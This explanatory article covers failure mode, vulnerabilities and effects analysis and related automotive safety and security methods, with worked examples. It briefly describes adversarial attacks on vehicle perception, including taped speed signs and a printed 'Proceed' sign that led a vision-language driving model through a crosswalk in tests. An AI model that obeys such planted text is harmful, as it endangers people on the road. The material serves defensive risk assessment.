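# Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA) for Vehicle Perception

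## Failure tables and how an automated vehicle perceives the road

Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) is a method for assessing, in one worksheet, how a technical system can go wrong by accident and how someone can make it go wrong on purpose. It dates from 2014 and extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older engineering tool that carmakers have used for decades. An FMEA is a table that lists how each component can fail, why, and with what effect. FMEA is less well suited to automated driving because a vehicle that steers and brakes based on sensor data can behave dangerously even when all of its parts work, and an attacker can cause this from the roadside without touching the vehicle.

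In February 2020, the security firm McAfee reported that its researchers had stuck a small piece of black tape on a 35-mile-per-hour speed limit sign and shown the sign to two Tesla cars built in 2016. Mobileye's camera system read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on a cruise control feature that could adopt the limit from the camera, the car began to speed up towards 85. The researcher at the wheel braked well before it reached that speed, and Fortune (2020) reported that no one was hurt. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", and the tape did not mislead a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera, though the firm tested that car very little. Mobileye objected, in a reply that appears in CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, that a human driver could misread such a sign too, and that it had designed the system to support drivers,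 not replace them.

An engineer who wants to record this event in a failure table has no obvious row to put it in. The camera delivered a good picture of the sign, and the cruise control responded as designed to the number it received. The sign-reading software gave a wrong answer, but nothing in it had broken and nobody had hacked it. The tape was on a road sign, which is not on any list of vehicle components.

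### How engineers fill in a failure table

FMEA goes back to the U.S. military in 1949. Ford adapted it for cars, and an American industry group consolidated the automotive version in 1993, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018). The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) now describes it as a seven-step procedure in *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025). A team first sets the scope of the analysis, then divides the system into elements, maps the interfaces between them and assigns each element its functions. In the fourth step, the team asks how each function can go wrong and links the malfunctions into a network that traces causes in small parts to effects on the whole product. The team rates each entry in the fifth step, then chooses countermeasures,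 names the people responsible, rates the entries again and writes up the results.

The vocabulary matters for everything that follows. A failure mode is the manner in which a component fails, as distinct from the cause and the effect. "The picture freezes" is a failure mode; a software error may be its cause. Effects come at two levels. A component effect is what the fault does to the output of that one component, and a vehicle-level effect is what it does to the motion of the vehicle. Here are two rows for a front camera that supplies a lane-keeping function, with ratings made up for illustration:

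| Failure mode | Cause | Component effect | Vehicle-level effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture partly blocked | Dirt on the glass | Lane markings missing from the picture | Lane keeping switches off; the driver steers alone | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| Picture frozen | Software error repeats an old frame | Picture no longer matches the road | Car steers for a stretch of road it has already left | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

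S stands for severity, O for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and D for detection. Each runs from 1 to 10, and a high D means that the fault is hard to catch before it does harm. The last column holds the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

It can range from 1 to 1,000, and a team that follows it deals with the highest numbers first. In the example, the team would deal with dirt before the frozen picture.

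Multiplying the three ratings is a well-known problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they only rank things. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying by it has no clear meaning. If the team had spaced the upper severity grades a little more widely, renumbering the current 8 as 9 and moving the higher grades up to match, the harms would still be ranked in the same order. But the frozen picture would score 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 and overtake the dirt in the table. Very different risks can also have the same score. A score of 60 may represent a deadly failure that the checks always catch (10 × 6 × 1) or a mild one that they often miss (3 × 4 × 5).

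An FMEA covers only what the team has included in its model of the system. VDA acknowledges that the analysis excludes risks from undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states, and that this limitation matters more in software. FMEA-MSR (for "monitoring and system response"), a variant for vehicles in customer use, replaces the occurrence and detection ratings with ratings of how often a fault arises in operation and how well the vehicle monitors it. It also starts from known operating states.

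The tape could still go into such a table. The row would belong to the sign-reading software, with "reports a wrong speed limit" as the failure mode and "altered sign" as the cause. This is a reasonable start, but the team also has to fill in the occurrence column. It can use test drives and repair records to estimate how often dirt covers a lens, but past frequency is a poor guide to whether someone will decide to put tape on a sign, particularly once the trick is public. FMVEA therefore gives attacks their own rows, with threat modes instead of failure modes and ratings of the attacker instead of a failure rate. The effect columns are harder to fill in, and explaining why requires following an image through the vehicle.

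### From sensor to planner

An automated vehicle turns measurements into motion through a chain of modules. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the chain into perception, planning and control. The first part, the perception pipeline, runs from the sensors through detection, tracking and fusion to the description of the scene that the planner uses.

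The sensors receive light or radio waves and pass on raw data. A camera produces a flat picture. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and direction. It works well in fog and rain but captures little detail.

A detector receives these data and outputs a list of objects. For a camera, the detector is usually a neural network, and each entry in its list contains a box in the picture, a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. A LiDAR detector produces three-dimensional boxes. Each list describes a single moment, so a tracker compares successive lists and matches the boxes that belong to the same object. The tracker outputs each object with its history, and it can briefly keep an object in its output when the detector misses it.

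Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one description of the scene, and it can come at different points in the chain. In early fusion the software merges raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera picture, before any detector has run. In late fusion each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished boxes. Khan and colleagues give the usual test for a match:

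IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

Here b_L is a LiDAR box, Proj(b_L) is its outline projected into the camera image, b_C is a camera box and τ is a threshold. IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If each box has an area of 10 and they overlap in an area of 8, they cover 12 in total, so the IoU is 8/12, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as one object. Fusion is meant to let one sensor make up for the weaknesses of another, but an attacker can target the matching rule itself.

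The planner uses the fused description to work out where the vehicle is, predict where other road users are going and choose a path, which the control module turns into steering, acceleration and braking. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the previous one's output being correct. An early error can therefore affect how the vehicle moves. In the 2016 Teslas, the chain was very short. The sign reader passed a number to the cruise control, and nothing in between rejected an 85 where the real limit was 35.

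### Adversarial inputs and their two kinds of effect

An adversarial input, such as the tape on the sign, is a scene or signal that an attacker has arranged so that a perception system misreads it. More recent attacks target other parts of the perception chain. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a pattern of black and white stripes that can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz attacked driving systems built on models that read text as well as pictures. A sign with the word "Proceed" could make such a model drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The team tested the attack in simulation and with a miniature car, and a change of colours could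 make it fail.

Adversarial inputs may work partly because of weaknesses in the networks themselves. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) distinguish weaknesses that come from poor data or training, which better data can often fix, from weaknesses built into the technology. They suggest that sensitivity to adversarial inputs may be built in. If so, a team cannot expect the next software release to eliminate misread signs, and the entry will stay in the failure table for the life of the vehicle.

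Evidence suggests that the vehicle-level effect of such an input cannot be inferred directly from its component effect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took published attacks that hide a traffic sign from a detector and tested them on four commercially available car models. They ran 30 combinations of sign, attack method, attacked vehicle and the substitute model used to prepare the attack. Of these, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

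One likely reason is that these cars have a memory for signs. Once they recognize a sign, they store its type and position until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the detector at every moment when it could have recognized the sign, whereas planting a false sign takes only one success. Suppose that an attack fools the detector with probability p at each of n independent moments. Hiding then succeeds with probability pⁿ and planting with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments, a hiding attack that fools the detector 90 percent of the time succeeds against the car only about 35 percent of the time, while a planting attack that fools it 10 percent of the time succeeds about 65 percent of the time. In practice the moments are not independent, because successive pictures look alike, but the direction of the result is right. When Wang and colleagues used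 success measures that take the memory into account, they found that some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less.

Sign memory is one of several things that can keep a detector's error from affecting the brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70 percent of the time but produced no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. This makes the effect columns hard to fill in. A team that knows the sign reader well can describe how the tape changes its output, but the effect on the car depends on modules that appear elsewhere in the table and on how they interact over several seconds.

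Bagschik and colleagues, who looked for hazards of a driverless vehicle that protects highway road works, observe that the harm from a malfunction also depends on the scene in which it happens. For example, unwanted acceleration is more dangerous outside a school than on an empty motorway. The researchers conclude that FMEA can give hints about how a system fails but does not cover effects on its surroundings, because the team would need a complete or at least representative set of scenes to trace those effects.

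### Three standards and two procedures

The car industry divides these problems among three international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a fault, such as when sensors or learned software perceive a scene inadequately. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, or protection against deliberate attacks.

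An adversarial input falls under both ISO/SAE 21434, because there is an attacker, and ISO 21448, because the system has no fault but performs poorly on an input that its designers did not foresee. ISO 26262 can also apply, even though nothing has failed. The edition that Bagschik and colleagues quote defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or as "unintended behavior" measured against the design intent, which would include a car driving at 85 in a 35 zone.

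Two of the standards include their own procedure. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, starts with a description of the system at the level of the whole vehicle. The team identifies malfunctions that could lead to danger in traffic and rates each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avert harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the development has to be. The team then writes a safety goal for each unacceptable hazard. The 2016 Tesla would do fairly well on controllability, since a person sat at the wheel and braked. Pavlitska and colleagues give adversarial inputs the worst controllability rating because a vehicle at level 4 of the industry's automation scale has no driver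 to fall back on.

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, begins with the assets that need protection, such as a function, a message or a cryptographic key. The team looks for ways to attack each asset, often using a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six generic kinds of threat. The team then rates how feasible each attack is and how much damage it would do, decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk, and turns the decision into security requirements. New attacks keep appearing, so a TARA is never finished. VDA asks teams to coordinate the TARA with the HARA and to add to the HARA any hazard that only the security side has noticed.

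Pavlitska and colleagues apply both HARA and TARA to a camera-based perception module, and adversarial inputs appear in both tables. The HARA lists them as a hazard, a misclassification that leads to a crash or a missed object. The TARA lists them as a threat, in which someone puts a sticker on a vehicle and the network fails to detect it. They rate the impact as high because of a potential crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. Including the attack in both analyses is a real improvement on leaving it to whichever department considers it first. However, the impact rating is based on the assumption that the detector's mistake persists through tracking, fusion and planning, where many attacks fail. HARA cannot show whether the mistake persists, because it works from the behaviour of the whole vehicle and does not require a detailed architecture.

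An example worksheet in VDA's own guidance, which ranks the risks of traffic sign recognition before any FMEA begins, shows how easily the categories can miss an altered sign. Its cybersecurity entry mentions tampering with camera data or software, and its robustness entry mentions poor lighting, dirt and weather, but neither mentions tape on the sign. VDA does recommend checking the camera against map data. A map with the right limit would contradict a reading of 85, whatever its cause, but the check becomes unreliable when the road authority puts up a temporary sign that the map does not yet contain.

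## The original FMVEA and its first use on vehicles

FMVEA first appeared in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2014), by Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues from the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Vienna University of Technology. They had industrial plants in mind, and their worked example is a stand for testing engines. They designed the shared worksheet to close a gap they saw in the standards of the time. The basic safety standard for control systems contained only a few security requirements, and most security standards dealt with business systems such as databases and servers, so a weakness that let an attacker cause an accident could fall outside both.

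### Two chains of cause and effect

To match the FMEA's chain of cause, failure mode and effect, Schmittner and colleagues built a second chain for attacks.

| Question | Accidental failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it possible? | Failure cause: the reason the item fails | Vulnerability: a weakness that someone can exploit |
| What sets it off? | A random event | Threat agent: a person with a motive and an aim |
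| How does it happen? | Failure mode: the manner in which the item fails | Threat mode: the manner in which the agent exploits the vulnerability |
| What follows? | Failure effect: the consequence for operation, function or status | Threat effect: the same kind of consequence |
| How bad is it? | Severity | Severity |
| How likely is it? | Frequency or probability of the failure | Attack probability score |

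FMVEA's main addition to FMEA is the threat agent. A worn bearing eventually fails on its own, but a vulnerability does no harm until someone exploits it. FMVEA therefore treats the risk from a vulnerability without a threat agent as negligible. The listed agents include hackers, computer criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, with motives such as ego, money and blackmail. All of them are people, and the original paper leaves non-human agents such as viruses for later work.

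Threat modes and threat effects are easy to confuse. A threat mode violates a security attribute, such as authenticity or confidentiality, while a threat effect damages a quality of the system, such as its reliability, availability or safety. An attacker who poses as a sensor violates authenticity, but whether the system then becomes unreliable, unavailable or dangerous depends on the system, its surroundings and what it is doing at the time. The team therefore has to work out the effect separately for each row of the analysis. In a vehicle, the effect can be far removed from the threat mode, as tests by Wang and colleagues on commercial cars showed.

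### Taking the test stand apart

The test stand has one or more measurement devices, which engineers can set up for different engines. An operator reads the measurements and changes the settings at a local panel, and by design neither should be possible remotely. Each device also stores data about its own condition. A remote backend system fetches these data over a GSM mobile phone network so that the plant can plan maintenance.

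Before they filled in any rows, the authors carried out a functional analysis. They started from a mission statement, "Dependable measurements of different systems", and broke it down into a functional tree, which lists the things the system must do to fulfil that mission. A function-device matrix then assigned each of 13 functions to a device:

| Device | Functions |
|---|---|
| Measurement device | Perform measurements; send them; store settings; load settings; store approved device conditions; store its own condition; check that condition automatically; send it; allow remote access |
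| Local panel | Read measurements; send settings; send approved device conditions |
| Backend system | Read the device's condition |

A connection matrix recorded which devices exchange data. The measurement device is linked to both the panel and the backend, which are not linked to each other. Its two links and nine of the 13 functions make it an obvious starting point, and the authors analysed it first.

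The matrices also determine what can have its own row. The engine on the stand appears in neither, although the worst attack in the worksheet would destroy it. This matters little to the analysis, because the engine can still appear in an effect column. A road sign is harder to handle, because it would have to appear as the place where the attack begins.

For each component, the team lists failure modes and threat modes separately and then examines causes and effects from both viewpoints. Engineers usually know from experience how hardware fails but have no such record for attacks, so Schmittner and colleagues take their threat modes from STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software. The last column below applies each entry to the measurement device. Only the spoofing example comes from the paper, and the others are made up to show the procedure.

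| Threat mode | What the attacker does | Attribute violated | Example on the measurement device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person or device | Authenticity | Poses as the device and sends false readings |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Alters the stored settings |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Changes a setting and leaves no trace of who did it |
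| Information disclosure | Reads restricted data | Confidentiality | Copies the measurements |
| Denial of service | Blocks a service or function | Availability | Jams the mobile link |
| Elevation of privilege | Acts with rights that belong to someone else | Authenticity | Uses a maintenance account to change settings |

A generic list lets the team begin before anyone has found a vulnerability. The team takes an entry, works out what it would mean for the component, follows the consequences and only then looks for a vulnerability that would make the attack possible. Some entries do not apply to every component. According to the paper, spoofing works only on connected devices and on functions that involve communication. STRIDE covers only threat modes, so the team has no similar checklist for threat effects and must rely on what its members know about the system.

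### Four ratings and their sum

In place of a failure rate, Schmittner and colleagues give each attack four ratings:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Target of opportunity | Mildly interested | Main target |
| Capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | No network | Private network | Public network |
| Unusualness | Restricted | Commercially available | Standard |

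Motivation and capabilities describe the attacker, and capabilities include money as well as knowledge. The authors call the sum of these two ratings the threat properties. Reachability and unusualness describe the target, and their sum is the system susceptibility. The two sums together make up the attack probability score:

attack probability score = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

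The attack probability score ranges from 4 to 12. Despite its name, it only ranks attacks by likelihood, as the ratings in an FMEA rank failures, and is not a probability. No score corresponds to a number of attacks per year.

The name "unusualness" is misleading, because a higher rating means a more common system. Attackers are likely to know less about a rare system and to need more effort to find its flaws, so a rare system gets a 1 and a standard one a 3. A team that gives its custom-built controller a 3 for being highly unusual therefore raises the score by mistake.

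Adding the ratings also means that no single rating can rule an attack out. For example, a controller with no network connection (1), built from standard parts (3), that is the main target (3) of a highly capable attacker (3) scores 10. According to the paper, a successful attack on a system without a public connection, in a restricted area, is relatively improbable. Yet in the worksheet, a hacker who attacks the test stand over the public mobile network scores only 8.

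### Four ways to pose as a measurement device

The published part of the worksheet has four rows, all for spoofing. In each row, the attacker gets between the measurement device and its partner on one of the two links and poses as the device.

| What the attacker does | Link | System status | System effect | Severity | Susceptibility | Score, insider | Score, hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
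| Sends false measurements | Internal | Normal operation | No longer reliable | Critical | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false condition data | Mobile | Remote query | No longer available, because of needless maintenance | Marginal | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login details | Mobile | Remote query | Integrity damaged | Insignificant | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts a change of settings | Internal | Change of settings | Unreliable and potentially unsafe | Catastrophic | 4 | 8 | 7 |

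The paper's discussion of vulnerabilities numbers the rows differently from the worksheet, and it places the false measurements on the mobile link and the login theft on the internal one. The worksheet has the two links the other way round, which makes more sense because measurements go to the local panel and logins come from the backend.

The scores can be reconstructed by adding the ratings in parentheses. The mobile link is open to the public (3) and uses commercially available parts (2), for a susceptibility of 5. The internal link counts as a private network (2) and uses similar parts (2), for a 4. An insider has picked this plant as the main target (3) but has low capabilities (1), for a 4. A hacker attacks opportunistically (1) with medium capabilities (2), for a 3. An insider on the internal link therefore scores 4 + 4 = 8.

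All eight scores are 7, 8 or 9. This is partly because sums of several ratings tend to fall in the middle of the range. Of the 81 possible combinations of four ratings, 51 add up to 7, 8 or 9. The scores in the worksheet depend only on which link the attacker uses and who the attacker is, so sending false measurements scores the same as blocking new settings when the link and attacker are the same.

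The insider's ratings are also questionable. The paper describes insiders as among the most dangerous attackers because they know the system and can easily get to its critical parts. However, the insider and the hacker get the same reachability rating on the internal link, even though the hacker would first have to break into the plant. Reachability describes only the system, so the insider's easy access doesn't affect the rating. Unusualness has a similar problem, because the people who run a rare system are familiar with it.

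The severity column took more thought and depended on what the analysts already knew about the system. An attacker who intercepts a change of settings can stop the new settings from reaching one device and confirm to the operator that they have arrived. A stand may have several devices, which would then be working to different settings. The stand can also tilt an engine to test how well its oil flows in curves, and if one device runs a different measuring cycle at that moment, the engine and the stand could be destroyed. This effect comes from several devices acting together, but a component table can hold it once somebody has understood it. The analysts could record it in a row for one device because they knew about the tilting, but the worksheet did not help them discover the effect.

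The row for false condition data has the opposite problem. An attacker who makes a healthy device look worn causes needless maintenance, and one who makes a worn device look healthy can hide a defect. The paper describes both possibilities, but the row has space for only one system effect and one severity. It lists the needless maintenance, rated marginal. A random fault would produce either error by chance, but an attacker who wants to do damage can choose the more harmful one, so a rating based on the milder result is too low for such an attack.

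### Severity times probability

Ranking the rows by severity gives different priorities for fixes than ranking them by score. Stolen login details have an insignificant severity but the highest scores, while the row with catastrophic severity has the lowest. The 2014 paper contains no rule for combining the two columns.

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017) give such a rule in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, which surveys seven methods and describes FMVEA in eight steps. In the last step, the team multiplies the severity rating by the failure or attack probability to obtain a risk number. For this description, the survey cites a different paper from 2014, in which Schmittner and other co-authors applied the method to vehicles. It cites the test stand paper only as an application of FMVEA. The multiplication therefore appears to come from the vehicle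 paper.

To see what the step would do on the test stand, suppose that the severities count as 1 for insignificant, 2 for marginal, 3 for critical and 4 for catastrophic. For the insider, the risk numbers are then 32 for the blocked settings, 24 for the false measurements, 18 for the false condition data and 9 for the stolen login. This order is sensible, but it is the same as the order of the severities because the scores vary too little to change it.

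Where the scores do matter, multiplying them by severity has the same weakness as the risk priority number, because the ranking of attacks can depend on how the team numbers its scales. An attack with severity 3 and score 6 has a risk number of 18 and ranks above one with severity 2 and score 8, which has 16. If the four ratings ran from 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, each score would fall by 4. The risk numbers would then be 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, which reverses the order.

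Risk numbers are also hard to compare when failures and attacks appear in the same worksheet. Schmittner and colleagues warn in the original paper that they had not calibrated their attack scores against failure probabilities, so a risk number of 24 for a worn part does not necessarily represent the same risk as a 24 for an intruder. All four published rows for the test stand describe attacks, so this problem does not arise there.

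### Single causes and missing data

The authors acknowledge other limits. They consider FMVEA best suited to qualitative, high-level analysis early in design. Like FMEA, it examines one cause of an effect at a time, and they warn that it could overlook multi-stage attacks, particularly those in which an attacker must take over several systems to reach the target.

Their own worksheet contains the beginning of such an attack. They rate the theft of login details as insignificant because the severity scale covers only consequences for dependability, not privacy, and stealing a password breaks nothing. They add that an attacker could use the login as a first step towards other attacks. Those later steps would be in other rows, each with its own severity and score, so a team could rate every row correctly and still have no entry for the whole attack.

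Fault trees can represent such combinations. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes, which are joined by gates. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) use the example of a locked door in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. A person is trapped only if there is a fire and the door is locked, so an AND gate joins the two events. Such a pair does not easily fit in a table with one cause per row. Security analysts draw attack trees in the same way, with the attacker's steps at the bottom.

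Schmittner and colleagues suggest that trees which combine faults and attacks could support an FMVEA, and they cite 2013 work by Steiner and Liggesmeyer. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, that method looks for the smallest combinations of events that produce the unwanted result. A combination of faults gets a probability, a combination of attack steps gets a rating, and a mixed combination gets both. This is less convenient than a single risk number, but it avoids the calibration problem because the analyst never has to convert one scale into the other. Steiner and Liggesmeyer tried the method on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

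Kolb and colleagues also explain why values for faults and attacks combine differently. If either of two independent faults can cause an accident, and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. If the two causes are attacks, an attack tree normally takes the larger value, so the result stays at 0.1. The rules differ because a system is exposed to all of its possible faults at once, whereas analysts usually assume that an attacker picks the best route. Even with good data on attacks, a team would have to decide which rule applies to a row where a fault and an attack can produce the same effect.

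Good data on attack frequency were hard to find in 2014. Schmittner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the security firm Trend Micro set up three internet decoys that looked like industrial systems, including a water supply plant and a factory's temperature controller. After filtering out automatic attacks, the firm counted 39 attacks across the three decoys in 28 days, or about 1.4 per day. Schmittner and colleagues warn against using such figures in calculations, partly because no long-term study existed. They also expect the frequency of successful attacks to change as attackers learn, so security measures become outdated faster than safety measures and need more frequent updates. A score that a team assigns during early design may therefore be out of date when the product is in use, which is a greater problem for cars because they stay on the road for many years.

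### Telematics and software updates

In a September 2014 workshop paper, *FMVEA for Safety and Security Analysis of Intelligent and Cooperative Vehicles*, Schmittner, Ma and Smith applied FMVEA to cooperative vehicles, which exchange data with one another or with roadside equipment. They looked for possible attacks and failure scenarios and assessed whether the method was feasible and efficient for such vehicles. Chockalingam and colleagues describe the system analysed as a telematics control unit, which connects a car to outside networks.

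In 2015, Schmittner, Ma, Schoitsch and Gruber compared FMVEA with a second method, CHASSIS. According to the same survey, they used an over-the-air system, which delivers new software to vehicles by radio.

Both systems resemble the test stand, in that a device communicates remotely over a link that an outsider may be able to reach. STRIDE suits this arrangement well because an attacker can forge a message's sender or alter its contents. Neither system belongs to the perception pipeline, since a telematics unit does not detect or track objects and an update system does not fuse camera and LiDAR data. The update system can still affect perception indirectly. An attacker who tampered with an update might replace the sign-reading software, and the threat mode for that row would be "tampering". The two studies support the use of FMVEA for attacks that arrive as data over a network, but provide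 no evidence about attacks that arrive as light through a camera lens.

### CHASSIS and the comparison

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) dates from 2012 and begins with what people do with a system, whereas FMVEA begins with the system's parts. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes eight steps in three stages. The analysts first draw diagrams of normal use, showing who uses the system, why, and in what order things happen. They then apply a set of guide words, such as "no" or "late", to each use to find ways it could go wrong. These "misuse cases" involve a faulty system for safety and an attacker for security. The analysts describe each case in a template and draw it as a sequence of events. Finally, they collect the results in tables and derive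 safety and security requirements. Chockalingam and colleagues add that the method includes discussions to settle conflicts, for instance when a security measure would interfere with a safety measure.

The 2015 study compared the two methods on six criteria: level of abstraction, comparability of repeated analyses, scope, suitability for rating risks, reusability of the results, and adaptability to a changing context. Torkildson and colleagues quote its finding that CHASSIS relies heavily on experts, and that a new group with different experts can bring new viewpoints that change the results. This can help a team that wants fresh ideas, but it is a drawback for a carmaker that has to show that a later version of a system is no riskier than the earlier one.

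Torkildson and colleagues then tried both methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. They also tried STPA-Sec, a method for finding dangerous control actions instead of failing parts. People still operated Revolt remotely at the time, and it lacked the sensors needed to track other vessels, so this study did not test FMVEA on perception either.

With FMVEA, the researchers mostly found hazards and threats that involved a single component, such as a lost connection, a failed update, or someone jamming the wireless link. With CHASSIS, they found hazards that involved a sequence of events. In one of them, the operator gives commands before completing the safety and security procedures, feedback from the boat is slow, and the boat carries out the commands too late. Each of these events could appear in a component table, but the danger comes from their order. The researchers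 also point out that, although FMVEA puts faults and attacks in one worksheet so that they can be examined together, a team can do the safety and security parts independently and may then overlook how the two affect each other.

The comparison was not entirely even, since the researchers applied FMVEA only to the boat's embedded computer. They chose it because the other components connect to it. Analyzing one component will naturally find single-component hazards, and may also have taken less time. According to a summary of the hours by Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, CHASSIS took roughly 50 percent more effort than FMVEA, and STPA-Sec took almost twice as much as FMVEA. Torkildson and colleagues themselves caution that the methods need such different inputs that they are difficult to compare directly.

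### A speed limit that arrives by radio

Cioroaica and colleagues made their own comparison on a vehicle platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel. A roadside unit sends the speed limit to the leading vehicle, which passes it on to the others so that they all drive at the same speed. The researchers consider FMVEA easy to learn and think it takes few resources to apply. They also expect different teams to get similar results, although they did not measure this. Their main reservation is that FMVEA concentrates on the functions of components and may miss critical threats to the system as a whole.

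They do not work through an example of such a threat, but their platoon can provide one. Suppose an attacker poses as the roadside unit and sends a false speed limit. FMVEA handles the leader's radio unit well. In its row of the table, the threat mode is spoofing, the component effect is a wrong limit, and the vehicle-level effect is a wrong speed. By the reasoning used for the test stand's mobile link in the FMVEA paper, a hacker would score 8. The second vehicle is harder to analyse. It receives an unaltered message from the real leader, so its radio unit has suffered neither spoofing nor tampering, and nothing in it has failed. If the team fills in the table one component at a time, it finds no fault or attack in any of the following vehicles, even though the whole platoon drives at the wrong speed.

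A careful analyst would trace the effect from the leader's row to the rest of the platoon, just as the original FMVEA example traces the blocked settings to the tilting engine. This is fairly easy in the platoon because the limit is a single number that passes unchanged from vehicle to vehicle. In a perception pipeline, however, each module transforms its input and may correct an error or make it worse.

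SAHARA, another method in the same comparison, rates failures and attacks on separate scales. It dates from 2015 and extends the carmakers' hazard analysis, HARA. The team carries out a normal HARA, then uses STRIDE to look for threats and rates each one by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how critical the threat is. Chockalingam and colleagues report that only threats with a criticality above 2 go forward to the safety analysis, because they may violate a safety goal. Cioroaica and colleagues found that SAHARA gives no clear direction on how to search a system for threats. FMVEA has an advantage here because it goes through the components one by one.

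### Where the method went next

In a later article in the magazine *ERCIM News*, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues recommend threat modelling, the technique that FMVEA combines with FMEA, for every phase of a vehicle's development, not just early design. Teams would keep a catalogue of threats and countermeasures, add newly discovered vulnerabilities to it and reuse it in other projects. This would partly solve the problem of outdated scores.

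The paper leaves hazards that arise without any fault to what is now ISO 21448, then in development, and calls for engineers in safety, security and system design to work together across the standards. It does not specify which of these engineers would enter the tape on the speed limit sign in the analysis.

The German car industry has kept the two kinds of analysis apart. VDA's 2025 guide to risk analysis for software has separate entries for 15 methods, including FMEA and TARA but not FMVEA.

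## A sensor chip register: scoring failures and attacks together

When separate teams analyse failures and attacks, each may rate a component without knowing how the other has protected it. In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), who work on functional safety at Bosch, propose a way to account for that protection in automotive chips. Like FMVEA, FTMEA lists faults and attacks in one table, but it then adjusts the ratings in each row according to how far security measures help against faults and safety measures help against attacks. Armato and colleagues argue that FMVEA and similar methods leave this interaction to expert judgement.

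### One register, two ways to corrupt it

Armato and colleagues use the example of a custom-built chip in a sensor module, which sends data to one of the car's control units. The chip contains a configuration register, a small piece of memory that holds calibration values such as gain, offset and filter coefficients. The chip multiplies the raw signal by the gain, so a wrong gain distorts every measurement. They name mistaken braking and inaccurate object detection as possible consequences.

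Suppose the register stores the gain in eight bits, and 64 (01000000 in binary) stands for a gain of 1. If a random fault flips the third bit from the left, the register holds 01100000, which is 96, and the gain becomes 1.5. A distance sensor would then report an obstacle at 20 metres as being 30 metres away. An attacker who can write to the register can also store 96 there, causing the same error. In FTMEA, this is a common effect, meaning a harmful outcome that either a failure or an attack can produce. The team looks for common effects before it calculates anything.

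The failure and the attack have the same effect but need different protections. The chip in the case study has a parity check, which uses an extra bit to record whether the number of ones is odd or even. A single flipped bit changes the parity, so the check detects it. But if the chip computes a new parity bit at every write, the attacker's 96 passes the check. The security measure is a lock that accepts a new value only from someone who has supplied a secret key. It can keep out the attacker, but it doesn't protect against a bit that flips in storage.

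Two of the accidental failures in the case study, labeled FM2 and FM3 in the paper, look more like writes than flipped bits. FM2 is an unintended write to the register. If the write changes bits at random and leaves the old parity bit in place, the parity check misses about half of the errors. The lock catches all of them, according to Armato and colleagues, because it changes what can reach the register. FM3 is a fault in the logic that handles writes, and the lock's alarm can detect part of it. The lock therefore protects against two accidental failures as well as against attackers, but a team that fills in an ordinary FMEA without the security engineers would not count this benefit.

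### Correcting the ratings

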